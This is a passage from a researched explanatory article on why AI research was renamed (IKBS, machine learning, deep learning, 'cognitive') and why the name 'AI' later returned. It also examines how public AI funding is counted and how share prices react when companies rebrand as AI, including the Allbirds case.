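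Universities also kept the name, and AI was becoming a standard subject while investors were losing interest in it. In 1988 a task force of the Association for Computing Machinery listed AI and robotics among nine core areas of computer science, and the association's 1991 model curriculum recommended nine hours of lectures on them for every student.

### Intelligent knowledge-based systems in Britain

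Britain's government-run Alvey programme deliberately avoided the name "artificial intelligence". It began in 1983 as a five-year collaboration between government, industry and universities. The government's trade and defence departments funded it jointly with the Science and Engineering Research Council, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1988). One of its four main parts was "intelligent knowledge-based systems" (IKBS). The online *Lighthill 1973 Report* records that this phrase was already in the title of the September 1982 review that led to the programme.

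Michie writes that the programme began in "scrupulous avoidance" of the term "artificial intelligence", because officials and their academic advisers from outside AI were still sensitive to Lighthill's criticism. Policy@Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018) also says the new name was meant to escape the old one's reputation, but credits the choice to leading AI academics, whom the programme's director, Brian Oakley, nicknamed the "artificial intelligentsia". It says they also considered "expert systems" too loose a term.

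The name "intelligent knowledge-based systems" (IKBS) was mostly a euphemism for AI. The IKBS programme included vision, speech and natural language as well as knowledge-based systems, and American researchers would have called all of this AI. Erik Arnold, a consultant who evaluated the programme, also used the old name. According to a 1989 summary in *Contemporary Cybernetics*, he found that IKBS had been a big success in reviving the fortunes of "Artificial Intelligence" in Britain, where probably only one university department had been able to do such research before.

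The name may have affected which projects received money. Lighthill had accepted useful automation and the study of the brain, but not the research that was supposed to connect them. Michie argues that the new name let officials support any work they could justify without that connecting research. Work on planning and search could pass as operations research. Logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives the answer, could stand on its own merits. Machine learning was much harder to justify in these ways, and Michie says individuals and companies had to keep some of it going without government money.

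This is one of the few cases where a new name seems to have changed what a funder paid for. The evidence is mainly Michie's word, and he had personal reasons to resent Lighthill's influence. He also hedged his account of the officials' motives with "it may be". A committee that disliked the connecting research could have excluded machine learning even from a programme called "artificial intelligence", so the name may only have reflected a decision it would have made anyway.

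The new phrase did little to help commercial buyers. In a report for business managers, the Butler Cox Foundation (1983) wrote that no topic in computing confused them more than intelligent knowledge-based systems. The foundation discussed actual products under the heading "expert systems", with eleven case studies from the United States, Britain and France.

### Machine learning

The term "machine learning" is much older than the AI winter during which it supposedly disguised AI research. Arthur Samuel of IBM used it in the title of a 1959 paper about his checkers program, one of AI's early successes. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* describes how the program played against people and itself, learned from its wins and losses, and was soon beating Samuel.

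The researchers who made machine learning into an organised specialty around 1980 also openly presented it as a branch of AI. Their best-known collection of papers, which Ryszard Michalski, Jaime Carbonell and Tom Mitchell edited in 1983, was called *Machine Learning: An Artificial Intelligence Approach*.

The methods then changed under the same name. In the 1980s a typical learning program searched through possible rules for one that fitted carefully labelled examples. Cardon and colleagues describe a shift in the early 1990s, when data became more plentiful and less tidy and often came as long lists of numbers. Researchers increasingly adjusted the settings of a statistical model to minimise its prediction errors, even if nobody could read the result as a rule. By the end of the decade many people in machine learning had more in common with statisticians than with the builders of expert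 systems.

According to Haigh's *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has suggested that the field should have been named "applied statistics" in the 1950s. That name would have suited machine learning in 2000 quite well, but it would have been a strange one for the expert system Mycin, whose rules came from interviews with doctors.

Companies with large collections of data had reason to buy machine learning whatever it was called, because they wanted to detect spam, recommend products and predict how much stock they would need. Cardon and colleagues write that the people who built these systems did not worry about how their work related to AI. This suggests that they were more indifferent to the older name than afraid of it.

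### Neural networks and deep learning

Neural network research had been changing names for longer, but its supporters were usually not trying to escape the name "artificial intelligence". The leading AI textbooks covered only symbolic methods. Patrick Winston's, the most widely used of the early ones, did not mention neural networks. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook had two sentences on them, one of which said that the book would not discuss them further. Haigh concludes that researchers pursued neural networks under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition" because others had defined AI in a way that excluded them.

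In 1986, David Rumelhart and colleagues published two influential volumes on neural networks, an approach they called "parallel distributed processing". According to Cardon and colleagues, Rumelhart's group chose this name to avoid the bad reputation of "connectionism", the usual word for the theory that thought arises from many simple connected units. "Neural computation" came into use around the same time and became the title of a journal in 1989. The term appealed to physicists and biologists as well as computer scientists, and the community it described had its own annual conference from 1987.

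The two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, published in 1986, helped to popularise backpropagation, a procedure that measures the error in a neural network's output and works backwards through its layers, adjusting each connection to reduce that error. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T Bell Labs used it to train a network to read handwritten postal codes, and banks later used similar networks to read the amounts on cheques.

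Neural networks then went through their own winter, and institutional support for them was very rare from 1995 to 2007. Most machine learning researchers preferred support vector machines, which separate categories of data by the widest possible margin and, unlike neural networks, are mathematically guaranteed to find the best solution. One computer vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that until about 2010 nobody who admitted to working on neural networks could get a paper published. The small group around LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio depended on the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research.

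Cardon and colleagues credit Hinton with introducing the name "deep learning" in 2006. "Deep" refers to the number of layers in a network, and the word let supporters dismiss rival methods as "shallow". The name was also partly a euphemism for "neural networks". In another story from the interviews, LeCun told a conference in 2012 that the winning networks were exactly the same as his models of the 1980s. He was exaggerating, because researchers had found new ways to train networks with many layers and had far more data and computing power. But in this case researchers had a strong reason to change the name, because reviewers were rejecting papers on "neural networks". The stigma came from within machine learning, so dropping the words "artificial intelligence" would not have removed it.

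### Data mining, computational intelligence and informatics

"Data mining" was mainly a commercial name, popular in the 1990s with people who searched the growing databases of banks, shops and telephone companies for useful patterns, such as which customers were likely to leave. Its research community grew out of a 1989 workshop on "knowledge discovery in databases" and held its first full international conference in 1995. Researchers borrowed decision trees and other methods from machine learning, and added techniques for handling data too large for a computer's memory. The name was poorly suited to making AI research look respectable, because statisticians had long used it as an insult for searching through data until some pattern turned up by chance.

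Engineers adopted "computational intelligence" as a joint name for three fields that the symbolic school of AI had mostly ignored. These were neural networks; fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true; and evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by variation and selection. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers held its first world congress under this name in 1994. But David Poole, Alan Mackworth and Randy Goebel also used the name in 1998 as the title of a textbook on logical AI, because they thought "artificial" suggested that the intelligence was not real.

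"Informatics" is the broadest of the substitute names, since many European languages use a form of the word for computing in general. The University of Edinburgh adopted the name in 1998 when it combined its AI department with computer science and cognitive science. Students could still take degrees in AI, but a historian who counted departments by their titles would record one fewer AI department.

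### How much people avoided the term

The most frequently cited evidence that researchers shunned the name is an October 2005 New York Times report by John Markoff. He wrote that at the field's low point some computer scientists and software engineers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of being seen as dreamers. This agrees with what the company employee said in 1984 and with the origin of IKBS. However, Markoff wrote only that some people avoided the term, and he was looking back on a period that he thought was ending.

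In Google's collection of books, references to AI were less than a third as frequent in 2010 as at their peak, and they were still declining. Authors were writing less about the subject under that name, but word counts cannot show whether researchers had renamed their projects or changed subject, or whether journalists had found something else to write about.

In February 2018, Cardon and colleagues made three searches of Web of Science, a database of academic publications. The first found 27,656 publications that mentioned "artificial intelligence". The second, for terms typical of symbolic research such as "expert system", "theorem prover" and "Prolog", found 65,522. The third, for terms typical of neural networks, found 106,278. Because only 27,656 publications mentioned "artificial intelligence", at least 37,866 of the symbolic publications (58 per cent) and at least 74 per cent of the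 neural network publications did not.

A paper can leave out the term "AI" without avoiding it, so these percentages don't measure avoidance. A paper about a Prolog compiler, for example, has no need to mention AI. Some of the search terms also have other meanings. "Minimax" is common in statistics and economics, and "lisp" is also a speech impediment. The totals combine all years up to 2018, so they do not show whether authors used the name less during the winter than before it.

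Cardon and colleagues also published a chart comparing the influence of neural networks and symbolic AI from 1935 to 2005. It shows symbolic work ahead from the 1960s until the early 1990s and neural networks clearly ahead from the middle of that decade. The chart is based on citations connected with two sets of technical terms, neither of which includes the phrase "artificial intelligence", so it is not a history of the name, although readers could easily mistake it for one. Since it starts in 1935, long before most of those terms existed, it must largely reflect which older works later authors chose to cite. The thousands of people who took up deep learning after 2010 cited the neglected papers of the 1990s, which would explain why neural networks appear dominant in years when, according to researchers Cardon and colleagues interviewed, it was nearly impossible to publish on them.

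Measuring how far researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" would require following the same people over time and checking whether they stopped using it while their methods stayed the same. Grant applications would be better evidence than published papers, because applicants choose their words for a particular funder. Comparing successful and unsuccessful applications would also help show whether the choice of name affected funding.

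## The return of the name in research and industry after 2012

In the early 2010s most people who worked on neural networks called their subject machine learning or deep learning rather than artificial intelligence. Their main conference, Neural Information Processing Systems, was outgrowing the American AI association's meeting. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists to join its programme committee, but Haigh reports that few were interested. In 2018 Google put the name "AI" on all its research. The methods had improved enormously in between, so it is hard to say how much of the shift was only a change of name.

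### The 2012 results and Facebook's laboratory

The best-known improvement came in a 2012 image recognition contest. Contestants wrote programs to label pictures from ImageNet, a database of 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. Geoffrey Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered AlexNet, a neural network with many layers. They ran it on graphics processors, which were cheap and could do many calculations at once. A computer vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that the best programs had been mislabelling about 27 per cent of the pictures, and that AlexNet cut this to 17 per cent.

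Hinton's team set up a company to exploit the result and called it DNNresearch, presumably after "deep neural network". They did not use the name "AI". Google soon bought the company and used the technique to let people search their photographs for bicycles or sunsets.

On 9 December 2013 Facebook announced a centre for artificial intelligence under Yann LeCun of New York University, as AFP reported in *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab* (2013). The university's notice, *Yann LeCun of the Courant Institute To Direct Facebook's New Artificial Intelligence Lab*, described the laboratory's subject as "artificial intelligence and machine learning". LeCun was also the founding director of the university's Center for Data Science. A writer for The Conversation told readers that Facebook was investing in "a thing called machine learning", that LeCun and a colleague would lead "artificial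 intelligence labs", and that the underlying technology was "deep learning". LeCun's work therefore had four names in one week, and the writer seems to have expected readers to recognise only "artificial intelligence" without help.

### IBM's preference for "cognitive"

For several years, IBM avoided the name that Facebook had adopted. Its Watson system had beaten human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 by searching a large collection of documents for phrases statistically similar to the clue. IBM first promoted Watson as artificial intelligence, then built a business around it under the name "cognitive computing". In October 2015 its chief executive, Ginni Rometty, introduced a Cognitive Business Solutions Group with 2,000 employees. The group replaced an initiative called Smarter Planet, and IBM advertised the new group with an eight-page newspaper insert. The trade publication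 AIwire (2015) still reported that the group would be selling "Watson's artificial intelligence software".

One reason IBM's researchers gave, in a profile for the Computing Research Association, *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing*, was that people had come to misunderstand artificial intelligence, for which the researchers blamed Hollywood and the media. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2017, Rometty said that the term "carries some baggage", according to Fortune (2017), which also discussed fears that automation would destroy jobs. That September she told Murphy (2017), in the Bloomberg Businessweek interview *Ginni Rometty CEO, IBM*, that there was "so much fear mongering about AI". She said IBM had deliberately chosen "cognitive" because it wanted to help people make decisions when they had too much information.

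Companies had dropped the name in the 1980s because managers worried that customers would associate AI with failure. Rometty worried instead that they would associate it with machines that succeeded and took their jobs.

By February 2019 Rometty was using the term herself, telling Fortune (2019) that clients had so far committed only "random acts of digital and AI". The same article reported a nearly universal belief that IBM had overhyped Watson, which Rometty denied. Haigh writes that IBM lost billions trying to turn Watson into a healthcare business. Using the word "cognitive" evidently did not protect IBM from complaints about hype. This may be a weak test of whether a different name helps, since "cognitive" implies thought almost as strongly as "intelligence" does.

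### Google Research becomes Google AI

On 7 May 2018, Google announced that its research blog and the blog's social media accounts would switch from "Google Research" to "Google AI". In *Introducing Google AI* (Howard, 2018), Christian Howard, who edited the company's research communications, explained that Google had been putting machine learning into "nearly everything we do". At Google, the older term "AI" was therefore now used for the newer methods of machine learning.

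Google also applied the name to work outside AI. Howard defined Google AI as all the company's advanced research, but promised readers results "in AI and across many other areas of research". Anyone judging the size of Google's AI effort by the title of its blog would have overestimated it.

By December 2023 Google had dropped the title it adopted in 2018, and the blog was the Google Research Blog again. Its posts that month included one on simulating traffic after large events and several on generating images and video. ChatGPT had been available for a year by then, and the name "AI" was more fashionable than ever. Commercial fashion therefore cannot easily explain why Google gave up the 2018 title, though it may explain why the company adopted it.

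### Explanations for the revival

Cardon and colleagues called the return of the name "an interesting enigma", because nearly all the recent progress came from methods that leading AI researchers had once mocked. The computer industry tends to invent new names for old ideas, but in this case, as Haigh points out in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM), people attached an old name to new technology.

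Haigh looks for the answer outside the universities. "Machine learning" and "large language model" sound technical, but most people know artificial intelligence from novels, films and video games. He argues that these associations also make industry leaders' predictions more believable. If people were warned that large language models will kill everyone, they would ask how, but anyone who has seen a *Terminator* film can already picture an artificial intelligence doing it.

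IBM's experience supports part of this account. The films that made the name easy to recognise also bothered IBM's researchers, so both the companies that used the name and IBM, which avoided it, seem to have thought that the public already had a picture of AI.

Haigh places the revival in the 2020s and connects it with the founders of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but Facebook had chosen the name by 2013 and Google by 2018. J.-M. Chauvet was already complaining in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) that companies of every kind branded themselves with "AI, Machine Learning or Deep Learning" whenever they could, which suggests that the technical names had marketing value too.

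Another explanation is that the technology had become more general. Neural networks worked on images, speech, translation and games, and DeepMind, a British company that Google acquired in 2014, went from playing the board game Go to predicting the shapes of proteins. Researchers who had one approach to so many problems had a better claim to a general name than the makers of expert systems, each of which did a single job. Haigh accepts that these methods repeatedly exceeded expectations, so his cultural explanation is compatible with this one.

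He also believes that the name leads customers to expect too much. His example is Steven Schwartz, a lawyer who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. When the opposing lawyers objected, Schwartz asked ChatGPT for copies of the decisions, and it made those up too. But ChatGPT's name does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", and its confident, well-formatted answers could have misled Schwartz whatever its makers called it.

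### Mentions in books and earnings calls

In Google's collection of printed books, use of "machine learning" rose so steeply during the 2010s that it overtook both "artificial intelligence" and "computer science". Use of "artificial intelligence" was growing again too, but it did not replace "machine learning". Wooldridge wrote in a history of the field that many machine learning experts would be surprised and possibly irritated to have their work labelled "AI". Haigh thinks this was no longer true by the time the book appeared in 2021.

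The financial data company FactSet publishes the most regular figures for business. It searches transcripts of the quarterly results calls held by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Butters (2023), in *Highest Number of S&P 500 Companies Citing "AI" on Q2 Earnings Calls*, found the term "AI" in the calls of 177 companies for the second quarter of 2023. FactSet counted 292 calls for the second quarter of 2025 and 306 for the third. Butters (2026), in *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing "AI"*, reported 334 for the fourth quarter and 337 for the first quarter of 2026, the highest in ten years and 68 per cent of the 498 calls held. The proportion was 92 per cent among financial companies, close to the 97 per cent for information technology.

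These counts show how widely companies talk about AI, but not how much they use it. One mention is enough for a company to be counted, so a chip maker whose whole business depends on AI counts the same as a retailer considering a chatbot. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) also observes that firms increasingly bring up AI when they discuss productivity, although AI's effects are not clear in the figures for the whole economy.

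The counts cannot show relabelling either. FactSet searches for "AI", so a company that used to say "machine learning" and now says "AI" about the same software adds one to the total. Searching the same transcripts for "machine learning", "big data" and "cognitive" would help. If the companies that took up "AI" used those terms less often in their calls, some of the increase would be due to relabelling. FactSet also uses the current members of the index for earlier years, which leaves out firms that have since dropped out and may have said less about AI.

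### How the OECD counts public spending

Governments rarely keep a separate account for AI research, so analysts who want to know how much they spend have to decide which of many thousands of grants count as AI. They usually judge by the words in the project descriptions. The most detailed international attempt is *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects* (Yamashita and colleagues, 2021), a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It covers 13 funding databases from eight countries and the European Union.

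The OECD team describes how it chose its search terms in a summary, *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D*. The team began by combining two existing lists, one from the subject headings that the US National Institutes of Health uses to index medical literature. A program then converted each term into a word embedding, a series of numbers that is similar for words used in similar contexts. The team did the same for the vocabulary of AI journals, looked for words whose numbers were close to those of terms on the list, and added the good candidates. They removed words that were too ambiguous, then repeated the search in the funding databases, since applicants may write differently from journal authors.

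Finally, they divided the list into core and non-core terms. Core terms, such as "machine learning" and "computer vision", almost always refer to AI. Non-core terms also have other meanings. "Neural network", for example, can refer to cells in a brain. A project counts as AI-related if its abstract contains at least one core term or at least two non-core terms.

A proposal to "train a neural network to find tumours in scans" does not count if its abstract contains no other term on the list. Adding "using machine learning" would include its grant in the national total without changing the work. The method either includes a project or excludes it, so a large medical trial that uses machine learning for one small task appears to count in full.

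However, replacing "machine learning" with "artificial intelligence" should not affect the total, because both are unambiguous terms for AI. The OECD's figures are therefore much less sensitive than FactSet's to the revival of the name. They are more sensitive to researchers starting to write "machine learning" where they would once have written "statistical model".

The number of papers a search finds can depend heavily on the terms used. When Cardon and colleagues searched for publications, terms typical of neural networks returned nearly four times as many papers as "artificial intelligence" did.

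Using its list, the OECD team found that AI-related funding rose from $207 million in 2001 to almost $3.6 billion in 2019, which is about 17 per cent a year. Part of the increase came from adding databases, because some agencies had no data for the early years. For the agencies with continuous records, funding rose from $525 million in 2008 to $2.2 billion in 2018, or about 15 per cent a year.

The increase was uneven. In 2014, two years after AlexNet, the total fell as AI-related funding at the NIH declined. European Union funding doubled in 2019.

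Later studies have tried to judge what a project does instead of counting terms. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (2026) used a large language model to identify, from the abstracts of 58,746 NIH projects from the 2025 fiscal year, those in which AI played a substantive part. *Unlocking the Potential of AI Researchers in Scientific Discovery* (2025) started with a keyword search, then used automated models, checked by people, to separate research on AI methods from research that applied them to science and to exclude articles that mentioned AI only in passing.

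Estimates of total AI spending, public and private, are even less settled. The OECD and the European Commission published a new method for measuring AI investment in September 2025. An accompanying article, *What gets measured gets managed*, warned that the funding commitments in headlines and press releases often lack "transparency, consistency, and independent verification". According to the OECD's *Measuring AI investment*, the method's "intensity coefficients", which set the share of a broader spending category that counts as AI, still need refinement.

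### Rewording and the spread of methods

Researchers have a reason to mention AI when an agency has announced money for it. They have matched their wording to a funder's preferences before. In the 1980s, for example, British researchers could present work on planning and search as operations research. If many applicants now present other work as AI, the official totals for AI will rise even though the research stays the same.

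The totals would also rise if the methods themselves had spread into other sciences. Both effects can be written into one equation. Let *u* be the share of projects that use AI methods, *m* the share of those projects whose abstracts contain enough of the listed terms to count, and *f* the share of all other projects that count because they mention AI in passing. The share that a keyword search reports is then:

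reported share = *u* × *m* + (1 − *u*) × *f*

Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 per cent of projects use AI, half of those say so clearly, and 1 per cent of projects that do not use AI mention it in passing. The search would then count 5.9 per cent of projects. If AI became fashionable, the same 10 per cent might use it, but with 90 per cent of them saying so and passing mentions rising to 3 per cent. The reported share would roughly double to 11.7 per cent without any change in the research. The same increase would occur if applicants wrote exactly as before and the share of projects using AI rose to about 22 per cent.

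There is good evidence that the methods spread. Haigh describes how developers packaged deep learning into code libraries that programmers could use with only a vague idea of how the algorithms worked, and how short courses trained people to apply them to their own data. When the OECD team sorted the projects they had found by topic, the most common projects in about half of the 13 funding streams applied AI to a particular area, such as medicine, instead of developing AI techniques. The spread also made AI papers harder to count. For *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), researchers had to look beyond the four subject categories of a preprint archive where AI specialists usually post their work. They identified the vocabulary that was unusually common in those categories, then searched for other papers that used a lot of it.

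None of these studies tests whether adding the words "artificial intelligence" to a proposal improves its chances. The OECD's databases could not provide such a test because they leave out rejected applications. Using a language model to judge each project's substance reduces the number of passing mentions counted, but the model sees only the abstract, which the applicants wrote. A better check on rewording would be whether projects that promised machine learning in their abstracts went on to train a model.

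European Union funding for AI doubled in 2019, and scientific methods seldom spread that quickly. New calls for AI projects could have caused the increase by paying for more AI research, by encouraging applicants to describe existing research as AI, or both.

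## What investors pay for the name

Share prices show the effect of the words "artificial intelligence" more clearly than grant decisions do, because funding agencies seldom explain why they chose one application over another. A listed company announces its new name on a known date, and investors can buy or sell within minutes. But companies usually announce a new line of business on the same day, and sometimes new financing, so the name alone may not explain a change in price.

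### How an event study works

An event study measures how far a share price departs from its expected path around an announcement. The researcher starts with a period before the announcement, often several months long, and fits a straight line relating the share's daily return to the return of the whole market. The intercept of the line, *a*, is the share's expected return on a day when the market does not move. The slope, *b*, is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1 per cent. The abnormal return (AR) is the actual return, *R*, minus the return that the line predicts from the market's return, *Rm*:

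AR = *R* − (*a* + *b* × *Rm*)

The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns for the days around the announcement. Researchers usually include at least one day before the announcement, in case the news leaked.

Suppose that a software company announces it will add "AI" to its name, and that its earlier returns give *a* = 0.05 per cent and *b* = 1.2.

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
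|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before | 0.5% | 0.65% | 1.0% | 0.35% |
| Announcement | 1.0% | 1.25% | 9.0% | 7.75% |
| Day after | −0.5% | −0.55% | −2.0% | −1.45% |

The share's daily returns add up to 8 per cent. Investors would have expected 1.35 per cent from the market's movements, so the cumulative abnormal return is the remaining 6.65 per cent.

A result like this for one company means little. If the share's abnormal return typically varies by 3 percentage points a day, it will vary by about 5.2 points over three days (3 × √3) even without news. Averaging over 100 similar companies reduces this chance variation to about half a point if their abnormal returns are unrelated. In a boom they often are related, because a whole industry rises together. Comparing each company with others in its industry, instead of with the whole market, reduces this problem.

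Even a precise estimate reflects everything investors learned during those days. If the company also announced a large contract, the 6.65 per cent includes that contract's value.

### The ".com" companies

Before the internet boom, researchers had found that an ordinary name change barely affected a company's share price. Average excess returns were below 2 per cent and not statistically significant. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) studied companies that switched to internet-related names and found cumulative abnormal returns of about 74 per cent over the ten days around the announcement. The shares did not drift back down afterwards.

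The increase was similar for all the companies, however involved they were with the internet. This result is the most important for judging the effect of a name, because investors who were carefully estimating future profits would probably have treated the companies differently. Adding ".com" revealed little about a company that already sold everything online, and a company with no online business had no internet profits to value. Cooper and colleagues concluded that a "mere association with the Internet" seemed enough to raise a company's value.

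Another possible explanation is that a company without an internet business was announcing that it would start one. Other research from the period found that investors reacted more strongly when a company combined its name change with other strategic investments, so they did not ignore substance altogether.

The sample was also unusual. Lamont notes in *Name changes as a bubble symptom*, an April 2026 article for the investment manager Acadian, that almost all of the 95 companies traded over the counter rather than on a major exchange. Such companies are mostly very small, and a few eager buyers can move their prices sharply. Brown (2026) writes in *A rose ai by any other name* that the increase lasted only until technology shares collapsed, although Cooper and colleagues had called it permanent.

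Economists call this kind of renaming "catering". When investors pay extra for companies with some characteristic, managers try to acquire it, and changing the company's name is one of the cheapest ways. Lamont gives examples from several booms. Around 1960, when investors wanted anything that sounded electronic, a company that sold record players door to door changed its name from American Music Guild to Space-Tone. Its shares went public at 2 and reached 14 within weeks. In December 2017 the Long Island Iced Tea Corporation became Long Blockchain, and its share price rose by almost 300 per cent.

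### Companies that took AI names

Lamont found 33 companies on major US exchanges that had adopted AI-themed names since 2023: four in 2023, seven in 2024, 17 in 2025 and five in the first months of 2026. Many had previously followed other fashions. The NFT Gaming Company, named after a type of digital collectible, became Gaxos.ai, and Global Mofy Metaverse became Global Mofy AI.

Lamont listed eleven of the name changes and knew of no spectacular price increase after any of them. The exceptions came in April 2026. Shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose 582 per cent in a day, and then shares in Myseum, which had annual revenue of $550, rose 129 per cent after it announced that it would become Myseum.AI. Anyone who read only the news coverage of these two would have greatly overestimated the usual effect. But Lamont did not calculate abnormal returns, so he could have missed an increase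 of 5 or 10 per cent, which would be hard to notice in such volatile shares.

*AI Rebrands* (Farran, 2026), an article for the investor-education company Finimize, reports a larger effect. At least 28 US-listed companies had rebranded or pivoted towards AI since 2023. At their peaks, they were worth a combined $8.7 billion (106 per cent) more than in the week before the change. By July 2026, more than half of that gain had disappeared, and seven of the companies were worth less than before.

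The figure of 106 per cent overstates the effect of the new names. Almost any share that goes up and down will at some point be above its starting price, so measuring at the peak nearly guarantees a gain. The figures also include any rise in the market as a whole, because they are changes in market value rather than abnormal returns. Adding up dollar values gives most weight to the largest companies, which may be the ones that really changed their business. Farran considers former cryptocurrency miners such as Cipher Digital more convincing than the rest, because large cloud companies want the data-centre capacity these miners can provide.

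Despite these problems, the later losses are informative because investors who bought at the peak paid for something that other investors soon valued much less. The ".com" companies kept their gains for longer, but they had changed their names while the market was still rising.

### Allbirds

Allbirds was worth $4.1 billion when it first sold shares to the public in 2021. By April 2026 its market value was about $22 million, and it had already agreed to sell its brand and shoe business. On 15 April Allbirds (2026) announced that an institutional investor would provide up to $50 million in convertible financing, which the investor can exchange for shares. Allbirds planned to rename itself NewBird AI and use the money to move into AI computing infrastructure. Its market value reached $148 million that day.

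Investors therefore learned about a new name, a new business and new money together. The financing was more than twice the company's previous market value, so it mattered greatly to Allbirds' survival. But money a company has to repay, or exchange for new shares, does not make its existing shareholders richer by the same amount. Most of the $126 million increase must have reflected hopes for a business that did not yet exist, or a belief that others would pay even more for the shares. Lamont accepts that Allbirds may have sincerely intended to change its business, but finds the increase implausibly large given how little new information the company had released.

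The company's old name may have mattered as much as the new one. Allbirds was a household name that investors had once loved, so Lamont thinks it had everything it needed to become a "meme stock", a share that small investors buy because it is popular online. Intelligize's *Allbirds Does Some Sole Searching* reports another possible cause. JPMorgan analysts had noticed a revival of meme stocks and linked it to a change in a rule that had required active day traders to keep $25,000 in their accounts. A company without Allbirds' following might have attracted little interest by announcing the same plan on the same day.

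According to Brown, Allbirds' share price rose from just over $2 to more than $24 and was back below $10 by the end of the month. Constantin (2026) reports in *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot* that the company dropped the planned name in June and called itself Smartbird instead. It hired Nadia Carlsten, who had run Denmark's AI supercomputing centre, and doubled its financing to $100 million, but it still had no customers and had built no infrastructure. The shares rose by more than 50 per cent on the morning of the announcement before falling back.

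Smartbird evidently did not need "AI" in its name to attract buyers. But it still described itself as an AI business, and the new chief executive and extra money were more substantial news than anything it had announced in April. Neither jump therefore shows how much the name was worth.

### Announcements and talk about AI

Most companies that want investors to associate them with AI keep their names and announce a project instead. Kurter and Bhatti's *The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns* is an event study of 138 such announcements, made from 2019 to 2023 by 53 companies in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies listed in London. On average, the announcements had only a marginal effect on returns. The returns varied by industry and type of AI investment, and were more negative for larger companies. This contrasts sharply with the ".com"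 companies, although an AI project changes only a small part of a supermarket chain's or bank's business, and investors may already have expected it.

*Analyzing the market's reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings* (Basnet, Elias and colleagues, 2025) examined how companies described AI in their official filings. Companies that disclosed concrete, actionable plans early gained an advantage, while the market penalized those that said nothing or made only vague statements. If investors rewarded any mention of AI, vague statements should have helped too. But companies with concrete plans may also be better at using AI, so investors may have been responding to the plans rather than to how the companies described them.

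In *AI Washing*, a 2026 conference poster, Li tries to separate what companies say about AI from what they do with it by measuring each independently. Li studied 721 US companies outside the technology sector between 2016 and 2024. To measure "talk", Li used a large language model to find statements in earnings calls about plans to develop AI within the company. To measure "walk", Li used résumés to count how many employees had AI skills. The résumé measure predicted a company's later AI patents and the earnings-call measure did not, which suggests that the résumés reflect real AI work.

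Companies that talked more about AI also tended to employ more AI specialists, because large and well-funded companies did more of both. This relationship disappeared when Li compared each company with itself over time. A company that talked about AI more than usual did not go on to hire more people with AI skills. Li counts 246 episodes up to mid-2022 in which a company talked about developing AI but hired no one with AI skills in the following two years. Some of these companies may have used contractors, who could be missing from the résumé data.

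Share prices responded to talk about AI first and to hiring later. An increase of one standard deviation in talk, roughly the difference between an average company and one that talks noticeably more, raised returns by 0.2 per cent over three days. Within a year, that gain had turned into a loss of 1.9 per cent. An increase of one standard deviation in AI staff had no immediate effect but was associated with a gain of 9.3 per cent over twelve months.

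Talking about AI has a tiny short-term effect on a company's share price compared with the jumps at Allbirds and Myseum. The effect was about seven times as large when a company was about to sell new shares, and companies talked more about AI at those times without hiring more AI staff. Executives whose pay depended heavily on the share price also began to talk more about AI two quarters after the release of ChatGPT, again without a matching increase in hiring. Both patterns suggest that some managers expected the talk to raise the share price.

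The long-term results are harder to interpret. Companies hire specialists when they expect to grow, so part of the 9.3 per cent may be due to good prospects unrelated to AI. Investors also cannot easily see new hires when they start, which may be why the price reacts late. Li's measure of talk covers only plans to develop AI, so it shows how much investors pay for a promise, and they might have paid as much for a promise of "machine learning".

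### Start-ups

Most start-ups have no daily share price, so researchers have to rely on how much money these companies raise from investors. A much-quoted comparison comes from *The State of AI 2019*, published in association with Barclays by MMC Ventures, a London venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. MMC's researchers individually reviewed 2,830 supposed AI start-ups in 13 European countries, reading their websites and product documents. According to Computing's *Forty per cent of AI start-ups in Europe aren't involved in AI*, they found evidence in 1,580 cases that AI was material to what the company offered. MMC rounded this to 60 per cent, which produced headlines about the other 40 per cent, but the proportions are closer to 56 and 44 per cent.

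HEC Paris reports that many of these start-ups did not advertise themselves as AI companies, although many readers took the finding to mean that two in five AI start-ups were lying. The list of companies came from analytics websites such as PitchBook and Crunchbase, according to SiliconANGLE (2019). The start-ups were not entirely innocent, since MMC's head of research, David Kelnar, said in remarks reported by The Quint that most would have known how these sites classified them, and a company that benefits from a mistake has little reason to correct it. Still, leaving a mistake uncorrected is different from making a false claim, and only some false claims lead to legal action.

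MMC's test could also have excluded companies that used AI. A delivery company might plan its routes with machine learning but not mention this on its website, or the machine learning might not be important to what its customers bought. But MMC defined AI broadly, as any computer system that performs tasks normally requiring human intelligence. Even with this definition, MMC judged that nearly half the sample did not use AI in a way that mattered to the business.

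The same research found that start-ups with the AI label attracted 15 to 50 per cent more funding than other technology companies. At least two things besides the label could explain this difference, which people often cite as the label's price. Start-ups that use AI may be better businesses, and they may need more money to pay for specialists and computing power.

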